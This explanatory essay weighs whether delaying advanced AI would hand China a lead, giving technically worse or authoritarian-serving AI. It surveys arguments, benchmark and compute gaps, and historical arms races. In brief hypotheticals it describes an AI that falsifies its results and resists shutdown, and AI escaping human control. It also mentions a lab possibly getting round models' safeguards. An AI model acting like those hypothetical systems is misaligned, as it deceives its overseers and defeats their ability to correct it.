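# Would waiting to build advanced AI lead to worse, more authoritarian alignment?

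## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

People who oppose slowing down AI development often argue that if the United States and its allies wait, China will build the most advanced systems instead. They say China would take less care to keep those systems under human control and would make them serve an authoritarian state.

People on both sides of this debate use its terms loosely. Waiting means any deliberate delay in raising AI capability, from one company holding back for a few months to every government agreeing to a halt and letting inspectors check. The debate is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A country's lead is how many months its best models are ahead of another country's. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use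 to train and run AI. It matters here because American companies develop the most capable chips and the US government restricts their sale to China.

### Two ways for alignment to be worse

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims people intended. "Worse alignment" can refer to two different failures, which people often confuse.

Technical alignment is whether an AI does what its developers intend, whoever they are. If a capable system lacks it, the result may be loss of control, in which AI acts against human intentions and people cannot correct it. The alignment target is the set of aims, values or people that developers train an AI to serve. Suppose a security ministry orders a system that reads every private message in the country and reports dissenters, and the system does so. Its technical alignment is excellent, but its target is wrong. If a hospital group orders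 a system to find cures, and the system learns to falsify its results and resist being switched off, then technical alignment has failed even though the target was fine.

American politicians who make the claim are mostly talking about the target of alignment. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told two conferences that whoever wins the race, "that nation's values are going to be reflected in AI", according to the committee's *We Must Do Both*. In a statement for one of his bills, published in the committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he said the leading nation will also set the pattern for how the whole world governs and applies AI. The worry is bipartisan. Colin Kahl, a senior defence official under President Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that if China dominated the world's AI supply, it would embed "CCP characteristics" (Chinese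 Communist Party) in its models.

Cruz and Kahl have slightly different worries, though. Kahl is concerned about the models themselves, including the slant of their answers. Cruz is at least as concerned about who controls them, since he predicts that AI in Chinese hands would become an instrument of global surveillance. Either problem could occur without the other, since a secret police force could use a model that gives bland answers, and a model could repeat the party line on history without ever harming anyone.

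Other speakers mix the question of whom AI should obey with the question of safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article critical of the claim. It is hard to tell from that sentence whether he fears AI that escapes control or AI that obeys the wrong government.

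### Four kinds of waiting

Like "alignment", "pause" has no agreed meaning. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate on pausing AI among forecasters, activists and people concerned with the long-term future. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous but that they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. They came closer to agreeing on what a successful pause would have to involve. Governments would ban frontier models, for example any that took more compute to train than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They would leave smaller models alone or put them under a regulator like the one for medicines.

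At least four different policies go by the name, and the claim about China bears on each of them differently.

If a single American company slowed down, its domestic competitors would be the first to gain. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. On that view, China gains little if one American firm slows down, as long as another keeps up the old pace.

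A country or a bloc of allies can slow AI development by law or by agreement while the rest of the world does not. The claim fits this policy best, and most people who make the claim seem to be thinking of it.

A country that is ahead can also delay and stay in front, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. If its rival keeps the same pace, a six-month pause would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months, but would put a country that was two months ahead four months behind.

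Finally, all developers able to build frontier models can stop together, under an agreement that each party can verify. Then none of them can overtake the others without cheating, and the dispute becomes whether such an agreement could be reached and kept.

### From the pause debate to a national strategy

Fear of a Chinese lead in AI is older than the argument about alignment. The publication Transformer traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that same year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In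 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. These early warnings were about commercial or military competition and hardly touched on alignment.

In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, for reasons that have little to do with national rivalry. She held that alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers try a method on a real system, see what goes wrong and correct it, and a pause would confine them to GPT-4 or weaker models. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. By her figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so after a ten-year pause that did not restrict hardware, AI would run at least 16 times faster. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, capability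 would jump, leaving researchers no time to notice and fix mistakes.

Belrose's remaining reason is an earlier form of the present claim. She argued that a pause in some countries would push the work underground and into places with looser rules. She expected the least safety-conscious researchers to leave first, some of them by working remotely for laboratories abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead while they had the chance. As they caught up, pressure would build to end the pause, possibly in a hurry.

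Belrose predicted that the countries that carried on developing AI would be careless, which is a point about technical alignment. She mentioned China only in passing, as a place where the public is unusually optimistic about AI. Her concern about authoritarianism was instead that the global authority needed to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny. She therefore opposed even a pause that every country joined, which she also thought very unlikely.

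Leopold Aschenbrenner turned the claim into an argument about world power. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. According to Lawfare, he released a book-sized essay called "Situational Awareness" on 4 June 2024. In its chapter *The free world must prevail*, he argues that whoever leads on superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological advantage large enough to dominate all others. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, with a billion automated scientists working on weapons, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improves itself fast enough.

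Past dictatorships were never permanent, since armies could stage coups and crowds could rebel. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that obey one person perfectly. This danger is usually called lock-in, meaning that a set of values or rulers becomes very hard to replace, possibly for good. Aschenbrenner says his worry does not rest only on American values being better. He does not claim to know what the right values are, so he wants to keep institutions that experiment and correct their errors. He also admits that he does not know what the CCP intends and that it might behave responsibly abroad, though he finds the record of such regimes discouraging.

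In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a larger American lead over China would leave more room for safety. He expects that developers may need to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months during the fastest progress, or give a large share of their compute to alignment research. He thinks the United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to do this, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin and would almost certainly race ahead. He adds that China could reach superintelligence sooner if it were willing to skip precautions. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see what they stand to lose by coming second. He would rather wait until an American victory is clear, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for safety norms and limits on proliferation.

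Amodei had a similar plan. In a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", he described an "entente strategy", which Transformer summarises as allied countries scaling up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. He returned to the subject on 26 January 2026 in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

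Amodei makes almost exactly this claim. If all companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, he writes, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He sees no way to talk them out of it, because the technology has such great economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a promise. His underlying worry is that each generation of AI helps build the next, so whoever reaches this loop first may become very difficult to catch. A stand-off between equal blocs would not satisfy him either, because each government could still use AI to repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to defend itself with.

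Amodei still grants that building AI carefully takes time, and that taking the time is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies. He proposes slowing the autocracies by denying China chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give democracies a buffer of a few years to "spend" on more careful work. He describes the result as a "slight moderation" in the pace of development. He returned to the case for a slowdown in an essay of September 2026.

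Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei opposes every form of waiting. They reject a halt by democracies alone and consider a verified halt out of reach, but they want a lead large enough that its holder can give some of it up and still be ahead.

### Anthropic's argument in "2028"

The most systematic version of the claim is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from 14 May 2026. It describes two ways the competition might stand in 2028, when the company expects to see transformative AI, meaning something like a "country of geniuses in a data center".

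Anthropic argues that the political system in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for the technology. Those rules will help determine whether AI is safe, whose security it protects and whose interests it serves. On this view, both technical alignment (whether AI is safe) and the alignment target (whose interests it serves) depend partly on where developers build the most advanced AI. Anthropic wants elected governments to be responsible for shaping the rules.

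Anthropic argues that it would matter greatly if the AI frontier were in China, because authoritarian rule has always needed people to do the watching and arresting, and this need has limited its reach. Amodei had written in January that the people who carry out a regime's orders often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Powerful AI may remove the need for them. Anthropic cites Xinjiang as a first example of this trend. Chinese security agencies there have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities on a scale that human officers alone could not have managed. Anthropic adds that China exports such tools to other autocrats.

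Anthropic also estimates that a government controlling a new AI capability could put it to military use within weeks. Its example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners in April 2026. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP would have been the first to use it, possibly against American infrastructure.

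Anthropic then turns to what happens when neither country is clearly ahead. Firms on both sides would feel more pressure to release models quickly and to skip prudent testing. Governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This step is as much about American conduct as about Chinese, and it would go through even if Chinese developers were every bit as careful as American ones. (Anthropic does not think they are. It judges their safety practices to be behind those of American laboratories, and it objects that they often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, safeguards included.)

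If a close race is the problem, a long lead would seem to solve it. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting now. In its favourable scenario, China doesn't match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set rules and norms. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. It believes these are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large, because the United States then has leverage to draw China into cooperation.

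In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, but China puts them to work faster in its economy and armed forces and sells cheap systems to much of the world. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks coming second by a few months could mean losing for good.

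To get the better outcome, Anthropic wants governments to close the loopholes through which Chinese developers still obtain American compute. It regards access to compute as those developers' main constraint. It also wants governments to promote American AI abroad and to act against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities.

None of these policies calls for American developers to slow down. In the favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, whereas using it to proceed more cautiously would shrink it. Amodei had explained the purpose of the buffer in his January essay, but the May paper doesn't specify how much of it, if any, developers should use for delay.

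### What the claimants stand to gain

Many of the people who make the claim have a financial interest in it. Anthropic sells models in competition with Chinese laboratories and accuses them of copying American models by distillation, so the rules it proposes would protect its business. Lawfare noted that when Aschenbrenner's essay came out, he was raising an investment fund based on its thesis. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy, in support of requests that included looser copyright limits on training data. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".

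Interests also seem to affect what people conclude from the rivalry. Anthropic concludes that the United States should keep American chips out of China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The critics also have ties to AI companies. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million, when it was called Open Philanthropy.

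A claim can be true even if it serves the interests of the people making it. Those interests do justify preferring evidence from other sources when there is a choice.

### The five premises

Set out as an argument against waiting, the claim needs something like the following:

1. If the United States and its allies wait, China carries on.
2. By carrying on, China overtakes them.
3. Chinese developers take less care than American ones to keep AI under human control.
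4. The AI they build serves authoritarian ends, and this lasts.
5. The resulting harm exceeds whatever the delay gains.

Whether China keeps developing advanced AI and whether it overtakes the leading country both depend on the kind of waiting. Under a verified halt, China stops too, by definition. If the leader slows down only as much as its lead allows, China can continue without overtaking it, provided the leader has measured its lead correctly. The claim therefore counts against a halt only if the agreement would break down, and against a slowdown only if the leader would misjudge its lead.

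Less care over control would make alignment technically worse, and service to authoritarian ends would give it a worse target. Either would be enough to make alignment worse, but the two do not simply add up. A regime can lock itself in only with AI that obeys it, so Aschenbrenner's perfectly obedient robot police would require somebody in China to have solved the technical problem. If Chinese developers were so careless that they lost control of a superintelligence, it would not serve the CCP any more than it served anyone else. A single system cannot be both out of control and obedient to the regime at the same time, so the more a defender of the claim relies on one outcome, the less they can rely on the other.

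A person could accept every step of the argument before the comparison of harms and still favour waiting. A delay is mainly supposed to lower the chance that American developers lose control of their own systems. The size of that reduction has to be weighed against the added chance of a Chinese lead, and against how much worse that lead would be than an American one.

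## If American developers slowed down, would China overtake them?

If American developers alone slowed down, Chinese developers would almost certainly carry on. The Chinese government has treated AI as a national priority since 2017, and a Chinese company has no reason to stop because its competitors did. It is much less clear that China would end up ahead. That depends on how far behind its developers are now and whether they could keep up their current pace without newer American models to learn from.

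### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The best-documented estimate is from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found a lag of about eight months.

CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, from many pupils' answers to many questions. Here, the pupils are models and the questions are benchmark tasks. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it succeeds half the time when the two are equal. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and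 mathematics. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task. The closest American match for V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only about two months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data, so I give the private results more weight. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it committed to its set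 of tests in advance.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, showed a similar split in July. On front-end coding, the evaluator Arena ranked it above both GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, and Fable 5, from Anthropic, and *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) presented this as the end of the American advantage. A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released results on its hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. CAISI called these results preliminary because they came from a small set of benchmarks. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability.

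AISI has tracked hacking ability over a longer period by comparing open-weight models with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The leading open-weight models in its comparison are all Chinese. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described the institute's July analysis of 70 narrow tests. GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between American models from August and November 2025. AISI estimated the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but found a somewhat longer gap on extended simulated attacks.

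Later measurements gave similar results. In October, *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's October model did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

Some comparisons make the gap between American and Chinese AI look very small. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. The anonymous website *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. The Stanford figure is based on Arena's leaderboard, which ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. When both answers are good enough for the user's purpose,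 that preference is a poor guide to which model could do harder work.

Counting in months also has a weakness, because it relies on release dates and developers sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The frontier has also kept moving. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch's combined index of many benchmarks, beating the previous record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

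In November, Dan Wang estimated the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution). Eight months is a reasonable working estimate for general ability, though the lead in a particular skill may be half that.

### The gap in compute

The United States is much further ahead in compute. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against roughly 6 million from Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's flagship for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. With a quarter of the chips and a seventh of the speed, Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

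Anthropic's *2028* cites the same 4%, from an analysis that projects that Huawei's share will fall to 2% in 2027. In June, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei's output was 1% to 2% of American production, based on estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

Chinese developers have more computing power than these figures suggest, because they have also bought, rented and smuggled American chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one, which matches Wang's figure. Anthropic cites a study's estimate that the ratio would be roughly 11 to one if Washington tightened its restrictions.

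*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Spending is just as lopsided. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2% of US GDP. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Private investment in AI was 23 times larger in the United States than in China in 2025, according to Stanford's figures. That comparison leaves out state money,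 and the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

National totals can mislead, however, because no single developer has all of a country's compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If Beijing pooled China's 10% in one project, it would have about as much as OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different dates and methods, but it shows that China has enough compute for a serious attempt at the frontier if the government takes it from all other users.

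### What Chinese developers take from American ones

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is shorter, partly because several American companies divide their country's compute between them, and partly because Chinese developers don't have to discover everything for themselves.

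Distillation is the most direct way to save that effort, since a developer needs only the stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, not knowledge of how the model works. Published research also helps, and product launches show competitors which ideas are worth the compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, there is no strong evidence that DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 used compute more efficiently than American ones, though better methods could in principle make up for Chinese developers' shortage of chips. Most advances in either country probably soon reach the other by diffusion or theft, according to the same source.

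Anthropic goes further, saying that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through their talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so its word alone isn't enough. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's poor hacking results as support for the charge. That reasoning is plausible because public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a model trained on their answers should be weakest at hacking.

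But three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a June model from Anthropic on simulated attacks. Either Moonshot found a way around the safeguards or it can build models with such skills itself. Nobody outside the company can tell which, and the answer matters a good deal for judging what China could do alone.

A better test of whether Chinese models depend on American chips and models may be under way. The commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that in November Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once. He expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that will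 be good evidence of dependence, though it will be hard to tell whether chips or models mattered more. If the gap stays the same, the case for dependence will look much weaker.

To the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work, an American slowdown would slow China too. If American companies stopped training better models, Chinese developers would soon run out of new things to copy. If American companies kept training but delayed release, Chinese developers would run out sooner, and the real American lead would grow even though published comparisons showed it shrinking.

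### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a follower is 8 months behind and keeps moving at the usual pace, while the leader slows to a fraction k of that pace. After t months the follower has made t months' worth of progress and the leader kt. They are level when t = 8 + kt, so

t = 8/(1 − k).

If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in 8 months. Catching up takes 16 months if the leader continues at half speed, and 32 months at three-quarters speed.

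Once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy. If it moves at a quarter of the usual pace without help, it needs another 24 months to gain a 6-month lead over a leader that has stopped, for a total of 32 months from the start. It never passes a leader that is still moving at half the usual pace, because it is slower on its own.

China can pull ahead only if its unaided pace is faster than the American developers' reduced pace. The answer therefore depends heavily on China's unaided pace, which no one has measured. The figure of a quarter of the usual pace is an assumption. If China could manage half the usual pace alone, it would need 12 months rather than 24 to gain the same lead over American developers who had stopped, and at the full pace it would need 6.

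Short pauses also look less dangerous under these assumptions. Suppose a country with a two-month lead pauses for six months. If its rival slows to a quarter of its usual pace after catching up, the country ends up one month behind rather than four.

The example favors the follower by assuming that copying works perfectly until the gap closes, though it would probably yield less and less as the follower caught up. It also assumes that the leader knows the size of its lead, which favors the leader. CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of that lead differed by a factor of four for the same model. After a six-month stop, the leader would still be two months ahead if CAISI was right, but would already have lost its lead if DeepSeek was right.

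### What could break this picture

The example treats each side's pace as fixed, but AI that speeds up AI research would change the pace. Anthropic expects this speedup to turn an advantage in compute into an advantage in methods and then a lasting lead. That favours the United States while both sides are developing AI, but after a full American stop it would favour China, because each new Chinese model could help build the next. If this raised China's unaided pace from a quarter of the usual rate to the full rate, China would need 6 months instead of 24 to build the six-month lead.

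Compute would still limit China, since automated researchers run on chips and need more chips for their experiments. An American developer that had stopped would also still have its own models and several times China's compute, so it could restart, but it might notice China's progress too late. It is hard to say how near automated research is. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, which might mean AI is speeding up research, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

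Theft could remove the lag immediately. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has the model without paying to train it. In the example, stolen weights would let the follower catch up on the first day instead of after eight months. Theft is a risk with or without a slowdown, but a slowdown that left powerful unreleased models on company servers would give thieves more to take. A slowdown could also give companies time to improve their security. Astral Codex Ten points out that SB 53, a California safety law, already requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights.

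Advanced chips also leak to China, which is a more familiar problem. Astral Codex Ten uses projections from the Institute for Progress for the compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to ten, and if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips, it would fall to about two. The blog estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. This cost estimate is rough, based partly on conversations with people in the industry, and it covers testing and disclosure rather than a pause. Even if it is ten times too low, chip policy matters far more to the American lead than rules of that kind.

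The smuggling is substantial. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the US government has extended its controls to remote cloud computing and, in 2026, to foreign use of Anthropic's most advanced models, but it still describes smuggling as a central problem.

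China would be more likely to overtake American developers if they waited many years rather than months. Somala and Bye think Huawei will probably remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and the total compute it makes. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's partner, TSMC, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Huawei is trying to compensate by making larger chips and linking 8,192 of them into one system. It also plans to stack layers of circuitry, but its AI chips won't have this until 2030, about two years after Nvidia's.

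These limits are likely to loosen after 2030, when Somala and Bye think China's own lithography machines might arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. China also has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen think its building of power plants could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). American developers face limited grid capacity and slow permits. A ten-year pause by the United States alone would therefore give up the main advantage that makes a short pause fairly safe.

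### What is Beijing racing for?

How fast China would advance without American help also depends on what it is trying to build. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's strategy is to "fast follow": it accepts models one to two years behind America's for perhaps a decade while it builds up its chip industry, and hopes to win by putting AI to work sooner in factories, robots and weapons. The blog argues that most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would worry more about being a year or two behind. It names Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as an exception. This account relies mostly on personal conversations, which are weak evidence of what a secretive government thinks.

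Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because they lack resources and partly because Beijing's policy steers them that way. Anthropic describes the CCP as highly motivated to lead in AI, but also notes that Beijing gives priority to spreading AI through the economy and to "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines.

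Beijing also refused the H200, a chip from the generation before the B300, when the Trump administration permitted Nvidia to sell it to China. A government that expected superintelligence in a few years, and thought compute would decide who got it first, should have bought every H200 it could. Protecting Huawei's market makes more sense for a government planning over a decade. The refusal is weaker evidence that Beijing is planning this way, though, if Chinese companies could still rent or smuggle better chips.

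If Beijing mainly wants AI for industry, China would keep developing it during an American slowdown but would not push hard to get past the level American models had reached. It could still gain in manufacturing and in military uses of the models it already had. Those gains matter for some versions of the claim, but they would not give China superintelligence first.

An American pause might change Beijing's aims. If Washington held back its most valuable industry because it feared superintelligence, Chinese leaders who had doubted the idea would have a reason to reconsider. Some might become more cautious, while others might see a chance to take the lead and pool the country's compute to try. Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar, argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that any American pause should come with a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in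 return. The American lead offers some protection during a slowdown of a few months even if that effort fails, but a halt lasting years would depend on Chinese restraint.

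## Were earlier fears that a rival would get there first correct?

American leaders have more than once hurried to build a weapon because they believed a hostile power would get it first. They were wrong about the German atomic bomb and about how soon the Soviet Union would have a large missile force. But when the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme.

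### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was well founded at first. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy. By the spring of 1939 the German war office had a secret project on nuclear fission, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). That August Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort, but that effort stayed small for three years.

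American fears peaked in mid-1942, according to the historian Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the bomb, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American programme.

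At almost the same time, the German government decided against a crash programme. Belfield (2022) explains in *Are you really in a race?* that its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that other arms production needed the materials and workers. German officials also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Their physicists continued modest research into reactors and made mistakes that nobody corrected. For example, they mismeasured the properties of graphite, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging.

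The Allies needed more than two years to find this out. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, partly because it could account so easily for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was indirect and that he could not treat the conclusion as final while real doubts remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to search German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. According to Wellerstein, Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

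By then the project no longer depended on its original purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined to deter Hitler. He left on Christmas Eve 1944, the only scientist to leave because that reason no longer applied. The laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and others because it might end the war with Japan sooner or because leaving might harm their careers. Most, he says, were content to let others decide how to use their work. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which was not close to having one.

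### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union did build a bomb and tested it in August 1949. It had started a nuclear programme ten years earlier, but gave it low priority after Germany invaded in 1941. The programme grew once spies reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb. In 1943 Soviet scientists learned from espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium, which they had thought impossible, and that it would make plutonium, which could also be used in a bomb. By the end of the war they had thousands of pages of stolen documents.

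According to Ord, historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. That estimate assumes the American project still took place. Without that project, Moscow would also have lacked proof that a bomb could work, and it expanded its programme again as soon as Hiroshima provided that proof. The total delay could therefore have been much longer. Belfield thinks it plausible that the American effort brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, though this can't be checked.

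American officials overestimated Germany, the rival they were racing, but underestimated the Soviet Union, which was copying their work. They expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build a bomb, and it needed four.

This does not make the 1942 decision foolish. One reader of the essay objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a moderate chance of it justified the effort. Belfield agrees that starting was defensible, but he argues that the Allies would have gained a great deal from better information in 1942, and that almost nobody changed course when they got it in 1944.

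### The missile gap

In the mid-1950s, American intelligence overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet. Analysts expected hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had about 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever produced 93.

The same thing then happened with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In February 1960, the forecast for mid-1961 was still 140 to 200 launchers. If that forecast was right, a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most American bombers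 on the ground.

In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still too high, and they later lowered it again. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, recalled that the Soviets actually had four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. Even the low end of the 1960 forecast was 35 times his count of Soviet missiles.

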